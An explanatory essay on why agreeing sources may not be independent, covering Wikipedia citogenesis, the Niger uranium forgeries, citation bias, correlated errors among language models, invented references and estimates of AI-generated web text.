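This is a rare case of vertical reading working better than lateral reading. Anyone who had looked for MacMasters elsewhere would have found books, newspapers and an official website that agreed with the page. Adam examined the page itself and noticed the photograph, the one element Alex had made by hand. This method isn't dependable, as the page was online for more than nine years before anyone raised the alarm. It worked here because the photograph was original evidence, whereas the books had only repeated the claim.

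To find the real inventor, the BBC reporter asked collectors, museum curators and others who work with old toasters. Several credited Frank Shailor, who applied for a patent on behalf of General Electric in 1909 for what became the first commercially successful model. A patent like this could have disproved the story at any time, because it has a date and a named applicant and does not depend on Wikipedia.

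### Uranium from Niger

Secrecy, like a missing credit, can hide whether two reports share a source. On 18 October 2001 the CIA told senior US officials that, according to a foreign government service, Niger planned to send Iraq several tons of uranium. The CIA noted in its bulletin that no other source corroborated the report, as the Washington Examiner's *The White House, the CIA, and the Wilsons* recounts. On 5 February 2002 a more detailed report arrived, also from a foreign government service. A CIA official attributed it to "a very credible source", and some of it seemed to confirm earlier accounts of meetings between Nigerien and Iraqi officials. The State Department's analysts remained sceptical.

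The Los Angeles Times' 2006 review, *Niger Uranium Rumors Wouldn't Die*, concluded that the seemingly independent reports all rested on forged documents that a former Italian spy had been trying to sell to Western agencies in 2001 and 2002. One US intelligence official told the newspaper it had been "the same bad information coming in different doors".

The blog emptywheel quotes a former CIA official on how this could happen. The seller, Rocco Martino, had taken the documents to a CIA station chief, who recognised them as fakes and threw him out. Italy then sent the Americans a similar report, and the CIA circulated it without knowing that the Italians relied on the same man. The blog's writer doubted parts of this account, particularly the date of the meeting. But agencies do hide the names of their informants even from allies, and without the names nobody can tell whether two reports come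 from one person.

In February 2003 US officials briefed the International Atomic Energy Agency, the United Nations' nuclear watchdog. They spoke of "two streams of reporting" and handed over copies of the documents, according to a declassified paper published by the U.S. Department of Justice. The agency's staff compared the copies with genuine correspondence from Niger's government, and in March the agency told the Security Council that the documents were not authentic. The Los Angeles Times' *French Told CIA of Bogus Intelligence* (2005) reported that French intelligence had already warned the CIA several times in 2001 and 2002 that there was no evidence for the allegation.

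The forgery doesn't settle whether Iraq wanted uranium. Joseph Wilson, a former ambassador sent to Niger by the CIA in 2002, reported that an Iraqi delegation had tried to open trade talks with a former prime minister, who believed the Iraqis were after uranium. The Los Angeles Times' *Merit Seen in Claims That Iraq Sought Uranium* quotes Wilson calling that account legitimate but denying that it supported the administration's claim that Iraq had tried to buy uranium. His evidence didn't depend on Martino's papers, so it counts as a separate source, though for a weaker claim than an attempted purchase.

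### How long hoaxes last

These cases are famous because they went so far, so they are weak evidence of what usually happens to false statements on Wikipedia. *Disinformation on the Web* (Kumar, West and Leskovec, 2016) measured this for whole articles about things that don't exist. It covered 21,218 articles on the English Wikipedia that volunteers had approved or queried in a first check of new pages, and that were later flagged as hoaxes and deleted. It measured survival time from the first check to the hoax flag.

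| Time after the first check | Share of hoaxes that editors had flagged |
| --- | --- |
| One hour | 90% |
| One day | 92% |
| One week | 94% |
| One month | 96% |
| One year | about 99% |

Most hoaxes are caught almost at once. A new hoax has about a 1% chance of lasting a year, but one that survives its first day has an 18% chance of lasting at least another year, and the odds keep improving with age. A likely reason is that volunteers check new pages systematically, whereas catching a hoax on an old page depends on a suspicious reader happening to find it.

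Most Wikipedia hoaxes that lasted at least a week had few readers. Of these 1,175 hoaxes, the median had three views a day, and 1% had 100 or more. Still, 24 hoaxes collected over 10,000 views each. Kumar and colleagues also used five months of server logs to count the links that people followed to hoax articles from search engines, other Wikipedia pages and the rest of the web. The average hoax had 1.1 such links, and 7% had five or more.

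The study probably understates the problem. It covers only hoaxes that somebody discovered, and in August 2020 editors found two that had each lasted more than 14 years. One was Mustelodon, an invented prehistoric mammal, which The Signpost (2020) called the longest-lived documented hoax on the site, at 14 years and 9 months. The study also leaves out single false facts in otherwise sound articles, because Wikipedia has no label for them. Citogenesis usually involves such facts, like a nickname or a quotation, and they are presumably harder to spot than a whole article about an invented animal.

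Kumar and colleagues then showed people pairs of articles, one genuine and one a hoax, and asked which was the hoax. People who couldn't search the web or follow links chose correctly 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They tended to trust well-formatted articles. A computer program chose correctly on 86% of the same pairs, largely because it used information outside the text, such as how often other Wikipedia articles had mentioned the subject beforehand and how many edits the creator had made. According to the researchers' summary, a program given only an article's appearance did no better than chance.

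### Wikipedia's influence on scientific papers

*Science Is Shaped by Wikipedia* (2017) reports a randomised experiment by Neil Thompson and Douglas Hanley on whether Wikipedia influences scientists' writing. They commissioned new articles on chemistry topics that Wikipedia lacked, published a random half and held back the rest. Then they compared the wording of later journal papers with both sets. The papers moved closer to the published articles than to the unpublished ones. Because the published articles were chosen at random, the difference can be attributed to Wikipedia rather than to topics that were becoming popular anyway.

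The effect on any one paper was small, around one word in several hundred, but it spread across a whole literature. Papers that the new articles cited also gained more citations. Thompson and Hanley regard this as good news, since a free encyclopedia helps researchers find ideas, and their articles were not hoaxes. But a journal paper and a Wikipedia article on the same subject may not be fully independent sources for cross-checking, and the paper's reference list is unlikely to show the connection.

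### Authority built from citations alone

Scholars can also create circular support without Wikipedia. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority* (BMJ, 2009), the neurologist Steven Greenberg mapped an example from research on inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease. Many researchers believed that patients' muscles produce beta amyloid, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease, and that this protein injures the muscles. Greenberg gathered every English-language paper in the PubMed database that addressed this belief and recorded which cited which. He found 242 papers and 675 citations, which formed 220,553 supportive citation paths, or chains of papers that each cite the next in support of the belief.

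A few hundred citations can produce so many paths because the number of paths multiplies with each generation of papers. Suppose two papers cite one experiment, two newer papers each cite both of those, and every later pair does the same with the pair before it. A paper in the eleventh generation then has 1,024 routes back to the experiment, through only 20 papers. An author who follows any of those routes finds apparent support, but they all lead to the same data.

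In this case, little data supported the belief. Four papers from one laboratory reported supportive experiments and received 94% of the citations to original data. Six papers whose data weakened or contradicted the belief received the other 6%. Greenberg calls this imbalance citation bias. He uses "amplification" to mean the growth of a belief through papers that contain no data on it, such as reviews, and "invention" to mean citing an earlier paper's hypothesis as fact. He found the same patterns in grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, where researchers sometimes used them to justify their requests for money.

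Greenberg's study covers a single belief, which he chose because he already doubted it, so it can't show how common such networks are. It does show that peer review of each paper doesn't prevent them. Every reviewer could confirm that a cited paper existed and supported the sentence citing it, and the belief would still rest on one laboratory's work.

### Dates, originals and Wikipedia's rule

Journal citations identify a source, but newspapers that copy from Wikipedia usually don't cite it, which makes Wikipedia's rule against circular sourcing hard to apply. In April 2024, its verifiability policy barred editors from citing Wikipedia articles in any language, websites that mirror them, or publications that rely on Wikipedia. The only exception was for articles that discuss Wikipedia itself. If a Wikipedia article cited a good source, the editor was supposed to confirm that the source supported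 the statement and then cite it directly. Whoever added or restored a challenged statement had to supply the source.

An editor who finds a newspaper story that fits an unsourced sentence must also work out where the journalist got the information. Sometimes the edit history is enough. If the story came out before the edit that first added the statement, the journalist can't have copied it from the Wikipedia article. If it came out afterwards, the journalist may have copied it, and the editor needs to look for an older source or for signs of original reporting.

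An anonymous Wikipedia editor wrote that the British comedian Dave Gorman had once taken a career break to hitchhike around the Pacific Rim for charity. After another editor questioned the claim, someone supported it in 2014 with an article in the *Northern Echo*, a regional newspaper, without checking whether the article predated the edit. It had appeared afterwards. Gorman denied the story on his own television programme in November 2016.

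A newspaper article that repeats a statement after it appeared on Wikipedia does not by itself prove circular sourcing, because most true statements also appear in newspapers after they appear on Wikipedia. The person concerned, or an original document, can settle whether the statement is true, but Wikipedia's policy lets editors include only what a reliable source has already published, even when they are sure of something else.

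In 2009 someone wrote on Wikipedia that the Casio F-91W, a digital watch, was released in 1991, and the BBC repeated the year in a 2011 article. People who contacted primary sources were repeatedly told 1989. Editors still struggled to remove the wrong year, because Wikipedia normally treats the BBC as reliable and doesn't accept private correspondence as a source. In 2019 KSNV, a Las Vegas television station, reported on the mix-up. Editors could then cite its story, and they changed the year back to 1989.

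## Why generated pages can agree without being independent

Agreement between pages is weaker evidence when they share an origin, and a short calculation shows how much weaker. Generated text makes a shared origin more likely and harder to notice. Different models make the same mistakes, can reword a text so thoroughly that nobody recognises the copy, and invent references that later papers repeat.

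### What each extra page is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the value of an extra page. It is simplest when written with odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after checking = odds before checking × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

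Suppose a reader initially gives a claim a 20% chance of being true, so the odds are 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. Suppose also that a page on the subject states the claim with probability 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false. Finding one page that states the claim multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio, 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The odds rise to 0.25 × 4 = 1, a probability of 50%.

If three pages are independent, the probability that all three state a claim is the product of their individual probabilities. That is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 for a true claim and 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008 for a false one. The first is 64 times the second, so the odds that the claim is true rise from 1/4 to 16, which is a probability of 16 / 17, or about 94%.

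If two of the pages copied the third, the copies contain the claim whenever the original does. The chance that all three agree is then the chance that the original contains the claim, which is 0.8 if the claim is true and 0.2 if it is false. The ratio is still 4, so the probability stays at 50% however many copies the reader opens.

Readers seldom know which situation they are in. Suppose there is an even chance that all the pages share one origin and an even chance that they are all independent. The probability that three pages agree is the average of the two cases:

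- if the claim is true, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.512 = 0.656
- if the claim is false, 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.008 = 0.104

The ratio is about 6.3, the odds are about 1.58, and the probability is 61%. With ten pages, the two averages are 0.454 and 0.100, so the ratio drops to about 4.5 and the probability to 53%.

So the claim is less likely to be true after ten pages agree than after three. Ten independent pages would all state a true claim only 11% of the time (0.8 multiplied by itself ten times), because one or two would usually leave it out, whereas ten copies would always agree. Agreement among all ten is therefore evidence of a common origin, the probability of which rises from 50% to 75% after three pages agree and to 94% after ten.

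| Agreeing pages | All independent | All from one origin | 10% chance of one origin | 50% chance of one origin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 50% | 83% | 61% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 50% | 82% | 58% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 50% | 69% | 53% |

Even a 10% chance of a common origin does a lot of damage.

The figures 0.8 and 0.2 are made up, and the calculation assumes that every page is equally reliable, including the one that the others copied. It also treats dependence as all or nothing, whereas real search results may include four copies and two pages with their own reporting. Unanimous agreement isn't suspicious when every decent page on a subject would state the claim if it were true, as with the capital of France. The reader also has to notice the pages that don't mention the claim, but someone who types the claim itself into a search engine will mostly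 see pages that state it, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the table suggests.

### Different models make the same mistakes

Two pages written with different companies' models may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tests this by counting how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. Overall agreement would have revealed little, because two good models agree on most questions simply by both being right.

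One study compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When both models in a pair were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with 13% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the figures were 60% and 33%. In a third test, 20 models rated how well 60 résumés fitted each of 30 job descriptions, and their ratings differed from human ratings in similar ways.

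Sharing a developer only slightly increased two models' agreement on wrong answers, by 6.6 percentage points on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 2.2 points on Helm, after accounting for the models' accuracy. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) compared 130 models only with models from other developers and also found that mistakes become more similar as ability rises.

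Random choice is a weak baseline, though, because some wrong options are tempting and people would fall for them too. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) used a stricter baseline that accounts for each model's habits in choosing wrong answers. It still found signs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models share confident errors, but one of its comparisons rested on only 12 questions and wasn't statistically significant. The paper lists flawed questions, similar training and common misconceptions as possible causes of shared errors.

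Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, came closer to what a cross-checker does, by having two models judge whether the same claim was true. The chance that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is zero if the errors are unrelated. The first part of the sum is what independent models would produce by bad luck, and the rest comes from erring together.

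In this study ρ was about 0.25 for the models' written answers. If two pages are correlated to the same degree, and each states a false claim with probability 0.2 as in the earlier example, both will state it with probability 0.04 + 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.08, twice the probability for independent pages. If the same correlation applies to true claims, both pages will state a true one with probability 0.68. The likelihood ratio for two agreeing pages is then 8.5 instead of 16, so a reader who was 20% confident in the claim should become 68% confident instead of 80%.

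Pairing models from different families did little to stop both from accepting the same false claims. Gorbett and colleagues measured this with probes, small classifiers that read a judgement from a model's internal activity. With one type of probe, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share depends at least as much on how often each model is wrong as on how similar the two models are.

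With more than two models, the same effect can be expressed as a number of independent votes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven companies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The effective number of votes is k / (1 + (k − 1)φ), where k is the number of models and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Here φ was 0.391, so the nine models were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. At that correlation, no number of models would be worth more than about 2.6 votes.

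When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with about 68% for each model alone. Unanimity was therefore good evidence, but nine equally accurate independent voters would have been right 99.99% of the time when they all agreed. Kohli's test items included many that people disagreed about, and for these the majority view isn't always the only defensible answer.

Newer models still get some of the same problems wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Every model was wrong on 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models would predict, though 17 is a small number to estimate from. Models that give different wrong answers are less likely to mislead a checker than models that give the same one,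 because a checker who sees pages contradict each other can tell that something is wrong. Chen also found that a varied group of models did better than repeated answers from one model of similar quality.

The most likely cause of shared errors is shared training text. Lewis Arredondo points out that a model can't distinguish a claim that many people have verified from one that many people have repeated. A student who asks a chatbot and then checks the web may be reading text copied from the same source both times.

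The models in all these experiments received identical questions, but people who publish web pages give their models different instructions and sources, and some correct the result. Errors on real pages may therefore be less alike than errors in these tests, or more alike if many publishers ask for an article on the same trending topic.

### Copies that no longer look like copies

Readers and plagiarism software can usually spot copying when the wording is identical. In Lewis Arredondo's food additive example, the health blog's wording was similar to that of the other pages, which might have warned an alert student.

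A language model can remove that clue in seconds by changing an article's sentences, order and headline while keeping its claims, and it can produce ten different versions this way. In the earlier arithmetic, three pages with the same text look like copies, so a sensible reader's confidence stops at 50%. If a model rewords them, they look independent and the same reader's confidence rises to 94%, although the evidence is no better.

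Before chatbots existed, some people disguised copied text with software that swapped words for synonyms to get past automated checks. The results were often absurd enough to give them away. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) give the example of "counterfeit consciousness" for "artificial intelligence". Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist at the University of Toulouse, built the Problematic Paper Screener to search for such phrases. It goes through 130 million articles every week, according to Retraction Watch (2025), a site that reports on errors and fraud in research. This kind of search can miss a fluent paraphrase, which may not contain any odd phrases.

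A rewrite still keeps the original's content, so two pages reworked from one source are likely to share the same figures, examples and omissions. A shared mistake is the best sign of a common origin, because independent writers will agree when they are right but seldom make the same unusual error. However, readers can use this sign only once they know the statement is wrong, which is usually what they were trying to find out. Models also make similar mistakes, so two pages may share an error without any copying. Those pages still aren't independent, because the error has one cause.

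### References to papers that nobody wrote

Language models can also make up the sources they cite. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), the share of invented references ranged from 11% to 57% across ten models. Invented references are convincing because they combine real parts. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, a news feature in *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) examine a reference to a nonexistent 2022 article on brief mental health treatments in the *Annual Review of Clinical Psychology*. The first author listed has published on the subject and with the co-authors, and the page numbers suit the volume. The DOI, a permanent identifier for articles, begins like those of real articles in that journal.

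Authors paste such references into their papers. Cabanac learned from an automatic alert that a paper in a dental journal had cited him. The citation gave his 2021 preprint a distorted title, listed *Nature* as the journal, and included a DOI that led elsewhere. One of the paper's authors told Naddaf and Quill that a chatbot had suggested the reference and that it got in by accident during drafting. Delta's *Number of ghost references in scientific articles growing rapidly* describes a researcher at Delft University of Technology who used AI to find literature supporting claims in an article and didn't check the results. Fifteen of the references didn't exist, and the authors asked the journal to retract the article.

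In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the largest count of invented references. They searched two scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers, then looked up the unmatched titles in Google Scholar. Even before chatbots, a small share matched nothing because of typing errors or obscure sources, so they counted only the increase above that share. They estimate that the four collections of papers they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year. The method can't show whether any particular reference is invented.

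Other teams looked for individual fake citations. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises Topaz and colleagues' 2026 *Lancet* study of biomedical papers. For the *Nature* feature, Naddaf and Quill worked with Grounded AI, a company whose software picked out the most suspicious of some 4,000 publications for journalists to check by hand. In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) went through every paper from three language-technology conference series, and *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) did similar work on computing education.

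| Count | What it covered | Invented references |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zhao and colleagues | Four collections of papers, 2020 to August 2025 | About 147,000 estimated for 2025 |
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedical papers, January 2023 to February 2026 | In one paper in 2,828 in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026 |
| Naddaf and Quill | About 4,000 publications of 2025 from five large publishers | In at least 65 publications |
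| Sakai and colleagues | All papers at three conference series, 2024 and 2025 | In nearly 300 papers, most of them from 2025 |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | One computing education conference, 2025 and 2026 | 3 in 2025 and 17 in 2026 |

Estimates of how common the problem is vary. The *Nature* figure implies that about 1.6% of publications had an invented reference in 2025, roughly seven times the rate Topaz and colleagues found for that year. The subjects and methods differ, and the *Nature* journalists checked only the 100 most suspicious publications, so their figure may be too low. All the counts that compare years show a steep rise. Invented references are still a small share of the total, between 0.2% and 1.9% in August 2025 in the collections Zhao and colleagues studied. They found that the rise came mostly from many papers with a few invented references each, which suggests that ordinary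 authors are accepting suggestions without looking them up.

Editors and reviewers miss most invented references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 biology preprints that contained untraceable references with the versions that journals later published, and 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

A false reference can then get its own record in Google Scholar, as Tay explains in *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*. Google Scholar reads the reference lists of the papers it covers and tries to match each reference to a document. If it finds none, it may create a record from the reference alone, with a title, authors and a citation count. This is useful for old books that aren't online, but it can also create records for papers that nobody wrote. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such records.

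In December 2025, education researcher Ben Williamson received a manuscript for the journal he edits that cited an article under his name, "Education governance and datafication", which he had never written. Williamson (2026) recounts in *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* that he searched for the title and found it again with a different journal, a different year and Nelli Piattoeva as co-author. Tay looked into a non-existent paper attributed to the same pair and found that Google Scholar listed 43 citations to it. The free version of ChatGPT told Tay that the paper existed and gave as evidence a journal's web page that cited it. The paid version sometimes recognised the fake because it found a social media post exposing it.

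It isn't clear how one invented title gets into so many papers. A paper summarised in Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?* argues that models combine real names, journals and keywords in predictable ways, so they could produce Williamson's title again and again. But in *GhostCite* (2026), models asked repeatedly for references repeated real ones far more consistently than invented ones, which makes copying between papers look more likely. Either way, the 43 citations are no evidence that the paper exists, because nobody who cited it can have read it.

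### The path of "vegetative electron microscopy"

Invented references can also return to the models, because developers train models on the same open papers. In one case, researchers were able to trace an error into training data because it was a nonsensical phrase, "vegetative electron microscopy." Scanning electron microscopy is a common way of taking highly magnified pictures, but there is no vegetative kind.

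Snoswell and colleagues trace the phrase to two 1950s papers in the journal *Bacteriological Reviews*, which printed its text in columns. The software used to digitise the papers read straight across the page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. The phrase later appeared in the English captions and abstracts of two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019. This was probably a separate error, since the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

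To find out whether models had learned the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", Snoswell and colleagues gave them snippets of the original papers to continue. OpenAI's GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, but its predecessor GPT-2 and Google's older BERT did not. The later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still made the mistake. By comparing what is known about the models' training data, the researchers identified Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, as the most likely source.

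In November 2022 a Russian chemist who uses a pseudonym noticed the phrase in a paper and commented on PubPeer, a website where scientists discuss published papers. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for fraudulent research, searched for the phrase and found more papers that used it. By early 2025 Google Scholar listed about two dozen. Springer Nature had retracted one of them in 2024 for several problems, including a compromised peer review. When Retraction Watch asked Elsevier about another, the publisher replied that the journal's editor accepted the phrase as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". Elsevier later issued a correction.

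Someone who checked the term in 2023 by searching for other uses would have found articles in peer-reviewed journals from several publishers, but none of them was evidence that the technique existed.

The evidence is weakest for the last step in this story, from the models to the papers. Magazinov suspected that machine-generated text had carried the phrase into papers that others then plagiarised, and it did become more frequent in the 2020s. But GPT-3 appeared only in 2020, so it can't explain the papers of 2017 and 2019. Most of the papers had authors from Iran, and Retraction Watch noted in *Seven years after ‘noncompliance’ finding, whistleblowers push for retractions* (2025) that anyone translating from Farsi could have made the same slip without a model. The experiments with GPT-3 prove that the error got into a model, but not that a model put it into any particular paper.

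Specialists caught this error because it made no sense. A model that learned a wrong but believable number from a bad scan would repeat it just as readily, and searching for odd phrases would not find it.

### Human sources share errors too

People's pages were never fully independent. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (2017) concerns an article called "The art of writing a scientific article", which about 400 papers had cited although it didn't exist. Gizmodo reports that Anne-Wil Harzing, a professor at Middlesex University, traced it to the publisher Elsevier, which had made it up to show authors how to format a reference. Most of the papers were conference papers of fairly low quality, but they appeared in the Web of Science, a respected index. Tay quotes an older estimate that only about a fifth of the people who cite a paper have read it. Some of the papers that cite Williamson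 and Piattoeva's non-existent article carry dates of 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so a person may have started that one as well. (Tay adds that the papers are so poor that their dates may be wrong.)

Human errors are also correlated, but less than those of models. Kohli reports 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes for human annotators, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models on the same three sets of questions. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77 over 568 questions. In earlier research, the correlation for human forecasters was usually 0.1 to 0.3, though they answered different questions.

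Generated text can also be more accurate than the text it replaces. Suppose a model that summarises good sources states a true claim with probability 0.95 and a false one with probability 0.05. A single page from it has a likelihood ratio of 19 and raises a reader's confidence in a claim from 20% to 83%, slightly more than the 80% reached with two independent ordinary pages in the earlier example.

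Some current models may be that good or better on some subjects. *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested models on conversations about stroke care. All seven models tested in October 2025 made at least one factual error, and OpenAI's o3 made nine. Four of the models tested in June 2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, made no errors of any kind. As models get better, they will also share fewer errors, even if their remaining errors are more alike, because two models can't both accept a false claim more often than the better one does.

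Better design can prevent invented references almost completely. Tay describes research tools that search a fixed database of real papers and give every retrieved passage a code. The model cites a passage by writing only its code, and a separate program checks that the code exists and replaces it with the full reference, so the model cannot make up a title. The model can still misreport what the paper found, and authors who use a general chatbot don't have this protection. In Zhao and colleagues' data, invented references were still increasing at the end of the period covered, although models had improved and many could search the web.

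Accuracy doesn't make up for a lack of independence when a reader judges a claim by counting the pages that agree. If ten sites summarize the same good source, the reader has only one source, which justifies 83% confidence, and any mistake in it appears ten times. Three independent ordinary pages would justify 94% confidence, even though each is much less reliable than that source.

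## How much generated text a checker meets

By August 2026, about a quarter of the pages on the open web contained text that a language model had written or edited. Such text is less common on government and university sites, but in 2025, 44% of 10,000 how-to searches on Bing returned at least one mostly generated site among the first ten results. Both figures come from software that guesses whether a person or a model wrote a text, and its mistakes can badly distort a count.

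### How researchers estimate the share

Researchers estimate how much web text is AI-generated by running an AI-text detector on a sample of pages. The detector is a classifier that estimates whether a model wrote a text, not whether the text is true. It flags some pages that people wrote (false positives) and misses some that models wrote, so researchers correct the result for these errors.

Suppose a detector flags 4.5% of the pages that people wrote and catches 72.5% of the generated ones. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, measured these rates on English text for a free detector from the company Pangram. For 1,000 pages, it would give these results:

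| Generated pages among the 1,000 | Generated pages it flags | Human pages it flags | Share of all pages it flags |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 45 | 4.5% |
| 40 | 29 | 43 | 7.2% |
| 200 | 145 | 36 | 18.1% |
| 400 | 290 | 27 | 31.7% |

When generated pages are rare, most flags are false alarms and the raw count is too high. When they are common, the misses outnumber the false alarms and the count is too low. One formula corrects for both errors:

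true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (share of generated pages caught − false-positive rate)

For the sample with 200 generated pages, that gives (18.1 − 4.5) / (72.5 − 4.5), which is 20%, the right answer.

The correction works only if the error rates are right, and rates measured on curated test collections often don't hold on real web pages. Visokay and colleagues set Pangram's detector to flag 1% of human texts in a test collection, but it flagged 4.5% of human-written English pages on the real web. A researcher who assumed the 1% rate still held would correct the 7.2% in the table to 8.7%, more than twice the true share of 4%.

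To find the real rate, the team ran the detector on pages that Common Crawl had saved before 2022. Hardly any generated text was online then, so they could treat almost every flag as a mistake. The detector flagged 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. The mistakes tended to be on the same sites, which suggests that the detector was reacting to site templates rather than the prose. As a check, the team ran Pangram's paid detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, and neither was among the 1,593 that the free detector had flagged.

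Misses are harder to measure, because researchers need text they know a model wrote, and the available collections mostly come from older models. Detectors can also become outdated quickly. In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) tested their method, which relies on a free detector called Binoculars, on websites they made with the AI site builder Wix. It recognised nearly all the sites they made in April 2025, but none of the 67 they made in September 2026, after Wix had overhauled its builder. It also missed every site they generated with GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. Pangram's paid detector caught all the new Wix sites, but running it on 100,000 sites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for Binoculars. He and Govindan therefore used Binoculars for their counts and treat the results as lower bounds.

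Researchers can correct for a detector's error rate across a million pages, but the errors remain a problem when they judge a single page. Visokay and colleagues give the example of the Caine Prize for African Writing. Its organisers put the winning story under review in October 2026, days after the award, because a journalist had reported that a commercial detector flagged nearly all of it. The author denies using AI, and the case was unresolved when Visokay and colleagues wrote.

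### Pages on the open web

Visokay and colleagues analysed 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots, taken between January 2019 and August 2026. They combined two detectors, Pangram's free one and Binoculars, and estimated their error rates separately for different kinds of page. In the latest snapshot, the estimated share with generated or AI-edited text was about 24%, with a 95% interval of 22.9% to 24.4%. The share varied a good deal with the kind of page:

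| Pages in August 2026 | Share with generated or AI-edited text |
| --- | --- |
| On the most-linked sites | 11.6% |
| On the least-linked sites | 27.5% |
| On .com addresses | 29.5% |
| On .org addresses | 14.6% |
| On .edu addresses | 6.1% |
| On .gov addresses | 5.8% |
| In English only | 32.8% |
| In other languages only | 17.0% |

The most-linked group is a few hundred sites such as the Internet Archive, the European Union, Harvard and the *Financial Times*. The least-linked group includes small businesses, local organisations and personal sites, such as a Swedish rabbit breeder and a Louisville dog-walking service. A checker who opens well-known institutions' pages, as Wineburg and McGrew's fact-checkers mostly did, therefore meets generated text less often than the overall rate of 24%. The differences between the groups remained among pages of similar length and language.

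The figures include pages that a person wrote and a model then revised, so they overstate how much text is written wholly or mostly by a model. They would count a local news story whose reporter attended a council meeting and used a chatbot to tidy the prose. That story is still an independent source on the meeting, because the reporter was there.

The estimate for other languages is the least certain. Pangram's free detector caught only 36% of the generated text in the one multilingual test collection. That collection doesn't cover French, Spanish or Japanese, and its generated text comes from 2023 models. If the detector actually caught half, the same number of flags would imply about 12%, not 17%. Other errors make the overall estimate too low. The two detectors tend to miss the same generated pages, but the researchers' model wrongly treats the lack of a flag from either as strong evidence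 that a person wrote the page. The model also lets detection rates change only once, at the start of 2022, although text from newer language models is harder to detect. Common Crawl leaves out most social media and anything behind a login.

Counts of new pages often give much higher figures or show a flatter trend. Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, studied 900,000 pages and reported in 2025 that 74% of new web pages "include AI content". That figure includes pages with only a little generated text, and He and Govindan criticise such studies for relying on detectors whose accuracy outsiders can't check. Graphite, another marketing firm, found that the generated share of new English articles rose sharply and then stayed level from early 2025 to early 2026.

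The generated share of all web pages can keep rising even when the share among new pages is level. Suppose 200 of the web's 1,000 pages are generated and publishers add 200 new pages, half of them generated. The generated share rises from 20% to 25%, or 300 of 1,200 pages. Visokay and colleagues found that the generated share of all pages grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

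Levelling off may also mean that detectors are missing generated text. He and Govindan tested 15 pages from each site to classify the site as mostly generated or not. Among sites that first appeared in Common Crawl in the second half of 2022, 2.0% were mostly generated. The figure rose to 25.0% for the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9% for early 2026. They suspect that the drop reflects newer models, whose text their detector, Binoculars, doesn't recognise.

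### Newspapers

American newspapers carried less generated text than the web as a whole. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram's detector on 186,000 articles that 1,500 newspapers published online in the summer of 2025. It flagged about 9% as partly or fully generated. The share was higher at small local papers, at papers with certain owners, and in weather and technology stories.

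The team read 200 of the flagged articles and found that 94% of the publishers hadn't disclosed any use of AI, so readers could rarely have known about it. Flagged articles were also 8.2 times as likely as the rest to contain invented claims. This ratio doesn't show how many flagged articles were wrong, so a checker can't treat the whole 9% as false.

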